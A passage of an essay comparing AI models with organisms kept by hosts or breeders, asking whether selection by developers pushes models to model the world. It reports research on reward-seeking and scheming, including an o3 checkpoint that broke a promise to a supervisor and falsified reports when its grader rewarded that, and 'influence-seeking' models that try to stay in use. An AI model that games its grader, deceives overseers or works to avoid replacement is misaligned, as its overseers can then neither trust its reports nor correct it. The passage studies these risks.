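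*On the naturalisation of teleology* (2021) raises a more general objection, that closure doesn't identify who or what ultimately benefits from a system's activity. This objection is hard to answer for companies. Owners can shut down a healthy company because its assets would sell for more than it earns, and it isn't obvious whether its activity was ever for its own sake or for theirs.

### Why statistical boundaries don't settle the matter

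Closure excludes many candidate systems, but the statistical boundary used in the free energy principle excludes far fewer. It requires only that the internal states give no further information about the external states once the boundary states are known.

Suppose five people stand in a row and pass a message along, each hearing only the person before. If we know what the third person heard, we learn nothing more about what the last two will hear by finding out what the first two heard. The third person is therefore a boundary between the first two and the last two. The second person is likewise a boundary between the first and the last three, and the fourth is one between the first three and the last. Nothing in the definition makes one of these the true boundary of a system.

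Computers have a similar layered arrangement. A chip exchanges signals with the rest of a server through its pins, the server with the rest of the data centre through its cables, and the data centre with the world through its fibre and power lines. If all influence between inside and outside passed through these layers, each layer would be a statistical boundary. Real layers also leak heat and have complicated feedback, so this condition may hold only roughly or not at all. Where it does hold, we could just as well draw a boundary around half the servers in the building. A statistical boundary between two things therefore doesn't show that either maintains itself.

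### Whether the need for a model passes to the parts

Suppose a company maintains itself and would fail if it misjudged its market. Virgo and colleagues' reasoning implies that the company needs internal states that distinguish market conditions calling for different responses. It doesn't follow that the AI model the company runs needs such states.

The company's state can be written as a pair (s, m), where s covers its staff, records and ordinary software, and m is the state of the AI model. If eight market conditions require eight different responses, the pair must have at least eight distinguishable states. A spreadsheet of orders, which is part of s, could supply all eight while m stayed the same. The requirement applies to the whole pair, so variation in either s or m can meet it.

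The same is true of an animal's organs. A bird that hides food for the winter needs to remember where the food is, and it would also die without its heart. But the heart doesn't need to carry information about the forest, because other organs can do that. It does need to respond to signals about the body's needs, since it has to pump faster when the bird flies.

A thermostat in the company's office has an even smaller job. It contributes to the company's survival, because staff might leave if the office were freezing. But it needs only a metal strip that bends with the temperature, however complicated the company's market becomes.

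A hired forecaster is different. If the company relies on an outside forecaster to predict demand, much of its knowledge of the market may be in the forecaster's head. The forecaster needs a good model of the market to do the job well, but need not depend on the company to survive, since a forecaster with several clients can lose one and carry on. If a company gave the same job to a language model, the model would need the same knowledge.

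So a part needs a model of whatever its task requires it to distinguish. Somebody may have assigned the task to help the whole system survive, but the part would need the same model if the task had another purpose. This supports the third position, that the pressure to model comes from tasks.

A company's survival can also depend on whether the information in its product is accurate. A map publisher has to know what its customers will buy, but its maps only have to be right about the streets. Similarly, an AI company may fail if its model is wrong about chemistry and customers leave. The model therefore needs to be accurate about chemistry, but not about the company's finances.

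### When models help to maintain the company

This comparison treats the model as a product, which is becoming less accurate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's family of models, wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase before February 2025. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%. The company cautions that lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

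Claude also does some of the research. In a project Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and designed every experiment. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of it in a week. But people chose the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

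Some of this work is maintenance. A routine upgrade at Anthropic began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer asked Claude to investigate. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the two to three days Anthropic says it would normally have taken. In April 2026 Claude also made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years.

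The weights used to depend on Anthropic's software and contribute little to it. Now they also guide work that repairs the software, so the closure may include them. Some of this work helps to train a successor, which is arguably a different system. But when a model repairs the software that serves it to customers, it helps to keep the same version in use. This is probably the best current example of a model contributing to its own upkeep.

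Claude's contribution is still replaceable. If Claude stopped working for a week, Anthropic's engineers could repair the most important software themselves, though more slowly, or use another company's model. People also still run the data centres. The weights now help maintain the company, as a team of engineers does, but they don't maintain themselves independently of it.

The new role affects what a model has to know. Predicting text didn't require it to represent whether the cooling in its own building was about to fail, but monitoring that cooling would. Finding the faulty setting required Claude to work out how different changes affected the training jobs. However, it would need the same knowledge to repair a customer's computers, which its own existence doesn't depend on, so the need for accuracy comes from the job in both cases.

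People at Anthropic still make most of the decisions that require a model of the market. Anthropic reports that Claude remains much weaker at choosing goals, and cites deciding what a team should build next quarter as an example of the most senior kind of work. There are signs of improvement. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked models to suggest the next step. Its best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. The researchers' choices were known to be poor, so the comparison doesn't show that models have better judgement in general.

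If a company let its model decide which products to build and how to price them, the model would need to understand the market, as the hired forecaster does. Unlike the forecaster, it could bankrupt the company that keeps it running. Its situation would then be more like the bacterium's, although another company could still buy the weights and keep running the model.

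## How developers' selection, retraining and retirement of models replace survival

If the company that owns a model goes bankrupt, the model's future depends on whether anyone wants to buy the weights. Developers and customers make similar choices at every stage of a model's existence, and a model that represents the world poorly is presumably less likely to survive them. These choices might therefore put the same kind of pressure on a model as the risk of death does on a bacterium, even though the model doesn't maintain itself. How far the comparison holds depends on what people look for when they choose.

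### From weight updates to retirement

The earliest selection happens during training and acts on a model's habits, not on whole models. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same task several times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to do what it did in the better ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this with an equation inspired by population genetics. If a behaviour appears in a fraction π of the attempts, and those attempts score Ā above the average, then each batch of training raises a measure of the behaviour's strength by

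Δθ = κη · π · Ā

where κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. A useful habit that appears in 20% of attempts therefore gains strength 20 times as fast as an equally useful one that appears in 1%. A habit that never appears gains nothing, however useful it would be. Reward also stops rising once every attempt at a task gets the same score, because no attempt is better than the others. With the constant fitted to a single training run, this approach predicted the gains in reward across 318 runs fairly well, with a correlation of 0.79.

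Developers then choose between whole models. They save many checkpoints, compare them and continue from the ones they prefer. Before releasing a model, they usually test it again, as Cursor does with each new version of Composer.

After release, customers do some of the selecting. Marginal Revolution's *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* compares buying a model to helping it reproduce, because the revenue pays for its successors. On this account, consumers favour useful or flattering models and armies favour obedient ones.

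Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives web browsers as an earlier example. Microsoft's Internet Explorer had a large advantage because some websites required it and users couldn't remove it, but it didn't keep up with changes in the web and people stopped using it. Microsoft released its final version in 2022 and moved to Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. So a product can disappear while its rival's design spreads. AI developers also reuse data, network designs and training environments, so traits can reach a new model even when developers train it from scratch. Some of the new model's training text may also come from its predecessors.

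People don't always retire the model with the least knowledge. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT again in February 2026. GPT-4o's own behaviour contributed to its return by making those users attached to it. But many of them missed its warmth, which is little evidence of how well it modelled anything except its users.

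Retirement needn't destroy a model either. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists, and to interview models about their preferences before retiring them. It retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users. Under such a policy, a model's weights continue to exist however badly it performs, so selection determines only which models people run and build on.

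### How a test changes what remains

Suppose a developer has 100 checkpoints of each of two kinds. One kind models users' needs well, and the developer keeps each of these with probability 0.6. The other kind doesn't, and the developer keeps each of these with probability 0.2. On average 60 of the first kind and 20 of the second remain, so the first kind's share rises from 50% to 75%. In general, if the first kind starts with a share p and the developer keeps the two kinds with probabilities a and b, its new share is

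p′ = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If the developer trains new checkpoints from the survivors and the trait carries over, a second round raises the share to 90% and a third to 96%. The calculation would be the same for two kinds of bacteria that survived a famine at these rates, even though the checkpoints did nothing to preserve themselves.

If the developer tests only arithmetic and both kinds are equally good at it, each kind still makes up half of what remains, whether the developer keeps 60% of the checkpoints or only 5%. A test can therefore be very hard to pass without favoring models that understand users.

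A test can also favour the wrong kind of knowledge, such as a good model of the test itself rather than of users. Suppose a third kind of checkpoint knows little about users but is good at predicting what the developer will check, and the developer keeps it with probability 0.8. If the first and third kinds started in equal numbers, the third would make up 57% of the survivors after one round.

### What gains influence during training

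In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) generalise this reasoning to the computations inside a single model, which they call "cognitive patterns". One such pattern might make a robot reach for rubbish whenever it sees some. A pattern gains influence over the model's behaviour if the actions it causes lead training to strengthen the pattern.

Mallen and Shlegeris draw a graph of causes and effects to predict which patterns will gain influence. In their example, a coding agent's reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model, a network trained to judge outputs. The agent's actions affect the tests and the score, and the resulting reward determines which patterns influence the agent after release. That influence may have further effects in the world. An agent can aim for any outcome on this graph, and training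 favours a motivation if acting on it tends to raise the reward.

Whether training strengthens a motivation can depend on what the agent is able to do. Suppose an agent wants a high number in the file where the developers record its rewards. If it can edit the file, it may do so without changing the reward used in training, in which case training doesn't strengthen the motivation. If it can't edit the file, its best option is to write code that passes the tests, and training then strengthens the motivation.

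Three kinds of motivation could do equally well on this simple graph, and they require the agent to model different things:

- A patchwork of separate motivations, such as passing tests in one setting and pleasing the reward model in another. The agent needs to recognise the setting but needn't know that training exists.
- "Fitness-seeking", which means pursuing reward, or continued influence, for its own sake. The agent needs a model of the grader or of how developers choose between models.
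- "Scheming", in which the agent wants something later, such as long-term power, and seeks influence as a means to it. It needs to understand much of the process, including how training differs from ordinary use.

Since all three can produce the same behaviour in training, developers can't tell from the reward which one a model has. Pretraining also matters, because a model starts with habits learned from human text. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models probably finish training without discovering some of the ways they could have cheated. This agrees with the Beam equation, in which a behaviour that never appears can't gain strength. An early penalty could similarly stop a model from ever trying a subtler version of the same trick.

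High reward therefore doesn't imply a model of the grader. Meinke (2026) makes this point in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* by distinguishing reward-hacking from reward-seeking. A reward-hacking system gets a high reward in a way its designers didn't intend. One well-known game-playing AI drove a boat in circles to collect points, although it had no concept of what was scoring it. A reward-seeking model reasons about what will earn reward and acts accordingly. This may lead it to behave well; for instance, it might decide not to cheat on a programming test because a grader would probably notice.

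### Whether models learn what the grader wants

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether a model follows its grader or the people it is supposed to serve. The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and similar documents. In one set of documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred the opposite. The other set reversed these preferences. The difference between the copies' behaviour showed whose preferences the model followed. The documents covered users' preferences as well as the grader's because a model told only what its grader likes may infer that users like the same thing.

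Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints followed the grader more when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so they hadn't simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences.

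In a more serious test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool and then choose between keeping the promise and completing its task. When the documents described leaders who wanted honesty but a grader that rewarded completing tasks, the latest checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time. When the preferences were reversed, it did so 9% of the time. The earliest checkpoint's rates were 40% and 24%. Results were similar on a task that gave the model an incentive to falsify reports.

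It is unclear how general this result is, because it comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and Højmark and colleagues had to adjust the method extensively before it worked reliably. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. This might mean that Olmo didn't become a reward-seeker, or that the invented documents didn't change its beliefs in the right way. The o3 result still shows that training can make a model's honesty depend on what it believes about its grader.

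Some evidence also comes from inside models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes training environments that are easier to cheat from harder ones, and that this distinction grew during training. When researchers altered the model's activations to oppose its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its reward fell. This experiment resembles those on Othello networks, except that here the model was using information about the process selecting it.

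Whether a model develops such a representation may depend on how varied its training is. In the mathematical toy model of *Physics of RL*, reasoning about reward can start out very rare and still come to dominate if the training environments are diverse enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. This could help researchers test such arguments on real models.

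The reasoning about variety applies the earlier argument against look-up tables to graders instead of the outside world. A model trained with only three kinds of grader can learn a separate habit for each. If it is trained with thousands, it will probably do better by learning to work out what the current grader rewards.

### What gets past developers' tests

Developers can select against reward-seeking if they can detect it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model control over its training in an isolated system. A model that cares only about its current reward should set that reward to the maximum, even if it knows the developers will then refuse to release it. An "influence-seeker", which cares about having influence after release, should turn the offer down.

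If developers keep retraining until no model fails, they might replace reward-seekers with influence-seekers, or produce a reward-seeker that has learned not to believe such offers. These are hypotheses about future models. The o3 results are evidence that a model can follow its grader, but not that it tries to remain in use.

Of the models that developers' selection could produce, an influence-seeker would come closest to having an animal's drive to survive. It would need to understand its developers, their tests and the reasons they might replace it. But trying to stay in use wouldn't be enough to meet the self-maintenance premise, because technicians would still maintain its hardware, and its weights could remain in an archive if it failed.

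Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulates developers using imperfect tests to select models over successive generations. Each of a model's beliefs has a true value and a separate effect on the model's test score. A harmful belief that improves the score counts as deceptive. When a belief's true value was unrelated to its effect on the score, the share of deceptive beliefs rose from about a quarter to 35%, because selection removed beliefs that lowered the score and left harmful ones that raised it.

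Stricter selection had little effect on the final share of deceptive beliefs, but better tests reduced it greatly, and to zero when test scores matched true value perfectly. Real models don't carry separate beliefs with fixed scores, so the percentages aren't forecasts. Still, the result supports the arithmetic example's point that what a test can distinguish matters more than how many models it eliminates.

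### Natural selection or domestication

Hendrycks argues that natural selection will make AI systems selfish, meaning that they will behave in ways that spread their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. The argument uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread more than others. AI models plausibly meet all three. For example, a company might tell its AI agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent has more options and will sometimes earn more, so other companies may copy it.

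Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets them too, and breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. The important question is who controls reproduction and what they select for. At present people decide which AI models to develop, release and replace, so Boudry and Friederich compare AI to a domesticated species. They don't think this makes AI safe, since people have also bred dogs to fight and an army might want a lethal AI system.

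There is some evidence that developers can select for good traits as breeders do. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness and found broad improvements on alignment tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on a small open model, and the training also made that model harder to push into a harmful persona. They found much weaker effects on other models and attribute this mainly to the quality of their training data and to newer models having less room for improvement.

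Hendrycks anticipated the objection about breeding and replied that people who seem to be in control often have to choose whatever keeps them competitive. On this view, almost all commercial AI development is already natural selection. Boudry and Friederich point out that competition has sometimes made a technology safer. Airlines that neglect safety lose passengers and pay for accidents, and regulators set standards for all of them. But plane crashes are obvious, and a model that has learned to satisfy its grader may look just like one that does what its users want.

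The two sides also disagree about deception. A selfish model that understood how developers select models might hide its selfishness, but Boudry and Friederich object that this argument assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. Reward-seeking offers a partial answer because it doesn't require the model to care already about its own survival. Training might first reward attention to the grader, and developers' tests might then eliminate only the models that do this obviously. It is unclear whether this would lead to a desire for continued existence, and no experiment described here shows that it has.

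Whether GPT-4o counts as "selfish" depends on the definition. Two years before its return, Hendrycks's examples of selfish behaviour included charming AI systems that people become attached to and so don't want destroyed. Boudry and Friederich note that, by the same reasoning, one could say the genes of cocker spaniels manipulate breeders by giving the dogs floppy ears. That description isn't exactly wrong, but human preferences already explain the ears, and they seem to explain much of GPT-4o's return too.

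Domestication therefore seems the better comparison for now, although AI developers often can't see the traits they are selecting. The comparison would weaken if AI systems began to copy themselves without human control, which Boudry and Friederich call "going feral".

### What selection makes worth modelling

For the question of world models, what the process penalises matters more than whether we call it natural selection or domestication. Hunger and poison can kill an animal even if nobody tests for them. Developers drop a model only for failures that affect something they measure or care about, so a model that is wrong about a subject nobody asks about can stay in use for years.

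Developers can also require far more of a model than an organism needs to survive. A worm can find food without knowing any chemistry, but a company can reject every model that fails a chemistry exam. This supports the third position, that survival is only one source of the pressure to model.

Different customers could put the same model under quite different selection pressures. Suppose many people believe that antibiotics cure colds. An app that keeps whichever model its users rate most highly may favour one that detects this belief and gives answers that match it. That model would need to represent its users' opinions accurately, but not colds. A hospital that compared each model's advice with what happened to patients would favour one that correctly represented antibiotics as ineffective against the viruses that cause colds, and neither model would have to do anything to keep itself running.

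## What organisms lose when hosts or keepers maintain them

Some organisms also depend on others for much of their upkeep. Aphids house bacteria that can no longer live anywhere else, and farmers feed cattle and keep predators away. If systems model their world because they have to maintain themselves, these organisms should model theirs less than their free-living relatives do. Many of them do seem to model less. But besides being fed, bacteria that move into a host usually have steadier surroundings and smaller populations, and either of those changes could explain why they model less.

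### How a lineage loses what it doesn't need

Biologists call the loss of genes or organs in such lineages reductive evolution. Part of the cause is relaxed selection. A free-living bacterium that can't make some amino acid may starve. But if a host supplies the amino acid, a bacterium with a broken gene for making it grows as well as its neighbours, so selection no longer removes the broken gene from the population. *Mycobacterium leprae*, which causes leprosy and lives inside its host's cells, seems to have gone through this recently. *Interactions in the microbiome* reports that its genome still contains more than 1,000 broken genes.

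Dead genes eventually disappear because mutations in most bacteria delete DNA more often than they add it. *Winding paths to simplicity* explains that this bias makes DNA that contributes nothing to fitness unlikely to last, even if no selection acts against it.

Small populations also lose useful genes by chance, which biologists call drift. Martínez-Cano, Reyes-Prieto and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of small prokaryotic genomes*, give two rough conditions for selection to preserve a gene:

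N · s > 1  and  s > μ

Here s is the advantage the gene gives, μ is the rate at which mutations break it, and N is the effective size of the population, roughly the number of individuals that contribute to later generations. Suppose a gene improves reproduction by 0.1%. In a population of a million, N · s is 1,000 and the gene is safe from being lost by chance. In a population of 500, N · s is 0.5 and the gene can be lost by chance. A host lowers s by supplying what the gene used to provide, and it lowers N by passing only a small sample of its bacteria to its young.

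Bacteria sealed inside a host also have no neighbours to get an intact copy of a gene from. Once every member of the lineage has lost the intact copy, the loss is usually permanent, so harmful mutations build up, a process known as Muller's ratchet.

A lineage sometimes benefits from losing a function. Sunlight produces hydrogen peroxide in seawater, but the ocean bacterium *Prochlorococcus* lacks the enzyme to destroy it because other microbes remove it from the surrounding water. *Rival phytoplankton contribute to the cross protection of Prochlorococcus from oxidative stress* suggests that competing phytoplankton helped make this loss possible. Martínez-Cano and colleagues describe the general idea, the Black Queen hypothesis, in which organisms that stop providing a service save resources as long as enough others still provide it.

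Losing the ability to make a nutrient benefits an organism only if it gets enough of that nutrient from elsewhere. *Limits to the evolution of metabolic dependency in spatially structured microbial communities* (2026) followed individual *E. coli* cells that couldn't make an amino acid for themselves. These cells had an advantage only when the researchers added the amino acid or when neighbouring cells leaked more than a threshold amount.

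### The smallest genomes

The bacterium *Buchnera* has lived inside aphids for about 150–200 million years. It makes amino acids that are scarce in plant sap, and the aphid supplies much of what *Buchnera* can no longer make. Brinza, Calevro and Charles (2013) compared five strains with their relative *E. coli* in *Genomic analysis of the regulatory elements and links with intrinsic DNA structural properties*. The largest *Buchnera* genome had 641,000 base pairs, or letters of DNA, and the smallest had 416,000, less than a tenth as many as *E. coli*.

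Planthoppers, another group of sap-sucking insects, house bacteria that have lost far more. Michalik, Franco and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent extreme reductive evolution in ancient planthopper symbioses*, describe strains of *Vidania* with the smallest bacterial genomes known, at 50,141 and 52,460 base pairs. By comparison, the smallest genome engineers have designed for a bacterium that can grow by itself in a rich medium has 531,000 base pairs.

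The ancestor of these strains had at least 169 genes, including 43 for making seven amino acids. The two smallest strains have 68 and 62 identified protein-coding genes and make only one amino acid, phenylalanine, for the insect. They evolved separately in groups that split about 263 million years ago, yet they kept nearly the same genes. In both insects, other bacteria carry most of the genes for making the missing amino acids. Michalik and colleagues found no lineage that had gained a gene.

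By contrast, a parasite discovered in 2025 has kept the genes for copying itself but seems to have lost those for processing nutrients. Harada, Nishimura and colleagues named it *Sukunaarchaeum* in *A cellular entity retaining only its replicative core*. It is an archaeon, a single-celled organism distinct from bacteria, and researchers know it only from DNA they found with a marine alga. Its genome has 238,000 base pairs and, according to the Chinese journal 科技导报 (2025), 189 protein-coding genes. More than half of the genome serves to copy the organism, and Quanta Magazine's *A Cell So Minimal That It Challenges Definitions of Life* (2025) reports no recognisable genes for processing nutrients. There is a slim chance that some of its unidentified genes do this work but have changed too much to be recognised.

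| Organism | Genome, in thousands of base pairs | Protein-coding genes | What the remaining genes are known to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | about 4,600–5,700 | more than 4,000 | Nearly everything a free-living cell needs |
| *Buchnera* of the pea aphid | 641 | 574 | Basic cell functions and most of the amino acids the aphid needs |
| *Sukunaarchaeum* | 238 | 189 | Mainly copying itself |
| The smallest *Vidania* | 50 | 68 | Basic cell functions and one amino acid for the planthopper |

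Each organism has kept the functions that are still under selection. An aphid whose *Buchnera* don't supply nutrients grows badly and leaves fewer young, so selection on aphids preserves the *Buchnera* genes that supply them. *Ecological and Temporal Constraints in the Evolution of Bacterial Genomes* notes that *Buchnera* has extra copies of genes for making tryptophan and leucine, although it has lost many other genes. *Sukunaarchaeum* probably does nothing for its host, so only its ability to spread remains under selection.

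### Fewer senses in steadier surroundings

What these organisms can detect matters more to the argument about modelling than how many genes they have. Galperin (2005), in *A census of membrane-bound and intracellular signal transduction proteins in bacteria*, counted seven kinds of signalling protein in 167 genomes. These proteins included histidine kinases, which typically detect a condition and signal to a partner protein, and the receptors that steer a swimming bacterium towards food.

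The number of signalling proteins grew roughly as the square of genome size, so a genome half as large tended to have a quarter as many. On Galperin's scale of "bacterial IQ", a score of 100 corresponds to 105 signalling proteins in a genome of 5 million base pairs but nine in a genome of 1 million. As genomes shrink, bacteria therefore tend to lose signalling genes faster than genes in general. *E. coli* has 30 histidine kinases and five steering receptors, whereas the parasite *Mycoplasma genitalium* has none of either.

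Such counts are a crude measure. A cell with many sensors may have no world model, though a cell can't respond to a change it can't detect. The census also left out the simplest regulators, in which a single protein both detects a substance and switches genes on or off.

The pattern fits the idea that upkeep by a host reduces the need to model. But Galperin attributes it to stable surroundings, and some cases favour that explanation. *Sulfolobus solfataricus* lives in hot acid without a host, and the census counted only nine signalling proteins among its 2,977 proteins, though it may have missed types peculiar to archaea. A bacterium from the rumen, the first chamber of a cow's stomach, had seven. *Sulfolobus* has to feed and repair itself, so self-maintenance evidently doesn't require many signalling proteins if the surroundings rarely change in ways that matter.

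*Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside aphids, has lost many of its regulatory proteins. Brinza and colleagues found that it has lost all its two-component sensors, the systems that use histidine kinases, and four of the six sigma factors its ancestor probably had. Sigma factors are proteins that direct the cell to read particular sets of genes. When researchers heated aphids or changed their food, *Buchnera*'s gene activity usually changed little.

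*Buchnera* lost some of its gene regulation because it lost the genes being regulated and no longer needed to control them. It has kept only 9% of *E. coli*'s pathways for breaking substances down, and in *E. coli* 83% of the genes in such pathways are regulated, compared with 40% of the genes for building substances up.

The gene *metR* regulates production of the amino acid methionine. Of the five *Buchnera* strains Brinza and colleagues compared, only the one from the aphid *Schizaphis graminum* still has a working copy. That aphid's diet may vary more in cysteine, an amino acid that the aphid and *Buchnera* can together convert into methionine. If this explains why the gene survived, *Buchnera* kept a way of responding where conditions still varied, even though its host maintained it.

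*Buchnera* may also respond in ways that early experiments missed. When researchers removed leucine from the aphids' diet, *Buchnera*'s genes for making leucine became more active after one day, but the difference was no longer significant after seven. *Changes in Aphid Host Plant Diet Influence the Small-RNA Expression Profiles* (Thairu and Hansen, 2019) compares *Buchnera* from aphids raised on fava beans and alfalfa, which differ in their amino acids and chemical defences. The study measured small RNAs, short molecules that can change how much protein a cell makes from a gene. In bacteria from the mothers' tissues, the levels of 131 small RNAs differed between the two diets. Some of them probably act on genes for making amino acids, but it isn't clear how much they change what *Buchnera* produces. *Symbionts with eroded genomes adjust gene expression according to host life-stage* (2025)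 reports that the symbionts of reed beetles adjust gene expression to both life stage and environment.

Some of the response to diet comes from the aphid. Thairu and Hansen cite earlier work in which several aphid genes that help *Buchnera* make amino acids became more active when the aphids fed on alfalfa. So the partnership can still respond to diet, but much of that ability now lies with the insect, which eats the plant and controls what reaches the bacteria.

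Drift makes the biological evidence even harder to interpret. *Chance and necessity in the genome evolution of endosymbiotic bacteria of insects* (2017) describes an experiment in which *E. coli* evolved under strong drift. The bacteria lost genes and control over gene activity in much the same way as insect symbionts, although they had no insect host. The study attributes only a small part of the symbionts' decline to the host. If that is right, weak regulation in *Buchnera* is partly damage that a small population couldn't repair, and we can infer little from it about whether regulation had become useless.

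### Parasites that still have to find a host

Parasites that face changing conditions often keep elaborate senses. *Bdellovibrio bacteriovorus* breaks into an *E. coli* cell, feeds and grows between its membranes, and then has to find another. Its genome is smaller than that of *E. coli*, but Galperin counted almost twice as many histidine kinases and four times as many receptors for steering. Bacteria that can live inside or outside a host, such as *Leptospira interrogans*, typically have complex sensory systems too.

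Even a parasite that never leaves its host may need to manage it. *Legionella pneumophila*, which causes Legionnaires' disease, injects about 300 kinds of protein into the cells it infects and so turns them into a place where it can multiply. In *Sukunaarchaeum*, much of the genome encodes large proteins that match nothing in existing databases. According to Quanta Magazine, its discoverers think these proteins sit on the membrane and help it interact with its host. The host is the part of the world that matters most to a parasite, and it may be the last part the parasite could safely stop detecting.

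Moving into a host doesn't always shrink a genome. *Genome size evolution in the Archaea* (2018) notes that extensive reduction occurs mainly in symbionts that can live only inside the host's cells and are passed from parent to offspring. Other symbionts' genomes vary greatly in size, and some are larger than those of their free-living relatives.

Stable surroundings don't explain everything. *Wolinella succinogenes* also lives in the rumen, where conditions are fairly constant, yet it had the highest "bacterial IQ" in the census. It is very mobile and can live on many different substances, so its way of life may be more demanding than its stable surroundings suggest.

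### Domesticated animals

Domestication is a similar test in animals with brains. Darwin noticed that domestic rabbits had smaller brains than wild ones, and researchers later measured smaller brains, relative to body size, in domestic pigs, sheep and many other mammals. In 2021 Ana Balcarcel and colleagues estimated that the brains of domestic cattle are about a quarter smaller than those of the aurochs, their extinct wild ancestor. Fighting cattle had larger brains than dairy cattle, which people handle much more and breed to be docile.

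We would expect this if animals need less brain once people feed and guard them. But breeders also select against fear and aggression, which could shrink the brain by itself. Evidence from mink suggests that the change is reversible. In 2023 Ann-Kathrin Pohle and colleagues reported that the descendants of mink that had escaped from fur farms had regained nearly the braincase size of wild mink. Feral mink have to look after themselves, but they also live in a more varied environment than a cage, so either difference could explain the recovery.

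A long-running experiment on Russian farm foxes better separates the effects of upkeep from those of selective breeding. Breeders selected one line for tameness and another for aggression towards people, with ordinary farm foxes for comparison. In 2021 Erin Hecht and colleagues examined 30 brains from these foxes. Contrary to the usual account of domestication, the tame foxes' brains weren't smaller, and both selected lines had more grey matter than the ordinary foxes. People fed and housed all three groups, so differences in upkeep can't explain the result, which apparently came from what the breeders selected for.

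In 2023 László Garamszegi and colleagues found that dogs' brains were about a quarter smaller than those of wolves of similar size. But breeds genetically further from wolves tended to have larger brains for their body size than ancient breeds did. If dependence on people simply reduced the need for a large brain, the breeds further from wolves would probably have smaller brains than the ancient ones.

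Brain size is also a poor guide to what an animal knows. In 2021 Hannah Salomons and colleagues compared dog puppies with wolf puppies that had spent more time with people. The two groups did about equally well on memory tests, but the dog puppies were better at finding food when a person pointed to it. The origin of this skill remains disputed, because in 2008 Monique Udell and colleagues found that wolves raised among people could follow pointing at least as well as dogs. Still, being fed by people hasn't stopped dogs from modelling the world. They have good reason to model people, who control their food and their access to most other things.

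### What drifts in self-copying language models

Hintze ran a digital version of this test with tiny language models that reproduce. Each model memorises a program that serves as its genome. When prompted, the model writes out the program, and running that program trains an offspring to write it out too. Mistakes in writing it out are mutations. Fixed software that Hintze calls "the box" runs the programs, prompts the models and supplies everything else they need, much as a host cell does for a virus.

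In one lineage, the genome contained a controller for a simple game. An agent with four sensors has to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The sensors have a gap in the middle, so one reading doesn't always show a block's size and the agent has to remember earlier readings. The controller is a table of 64 letters that gives a movement and a new memory state for each combination of sensor readings and memory. At each step, Hintze tested offspring and continued with the one whose controller scored best, provided it could reproduce.

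The original controller handled 47.5% of the trials correctly. After eight steps, its descendant did better than any controller without memory could, and at step 107 it handled every trial correctly. When Hintze held its memory at a single value, its score fell to 50%, so it was using the memory to track something it could no longer see. The model and the world it represented were both very small, but the model improved because selection depended on the task, even though the lineage's upkeep came almost entirely from outside.

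Other parts of the same genome got worse. A mutation at step 2 interfered with the rule for stopping training, and the number of arithmetic operations needed to make a copy doubled from 11.5 to 23.1 trillion. That number didn't count towards the score, so the mutation stayed. At step 97, the part of the program that introduced variation into the controller lost the ability to write three of the 12 letters.

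Another lineage carried 100 facts, such as the capital of France, and at the start its models could answer questions about all of them. Hintze selected for accurate and efficient copying but not for knowledge. After 300 steps, 26 of the facts had mutated, mostly in the wording of the question. The model could still answer 84 of the 100 original questions.

A third lineage shows how far a model can shrink when its job is easy. It carried a story that nothing ever read, and selection again favoured accurate copying that used little computation. The computation needed for each copy fell from 60 trillion operations to 2.6 billion. The model lost its attention layer, the part that lets a language model relate one piece of text to earlier pieces, because it could reproduce a fixed text by storing which character belonged in each position. Like *Buchnera*, it dropped machinery that its remaining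 work didn't require. The story also decayed, from 2,141 characters to 1,282.

In all three lineages, what happened to a part of the genome depended on whether it affected selection. The box gave each lineage the same kind of support, so the support can't explain why the controller improved while the facts decayed.

### Why stored weights don't decay in the same way

These losses need a source of change. If each fact has a probability u of mutating at each step, and nothing selects for it, the share still intact after t steps is

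(1 − u)^t

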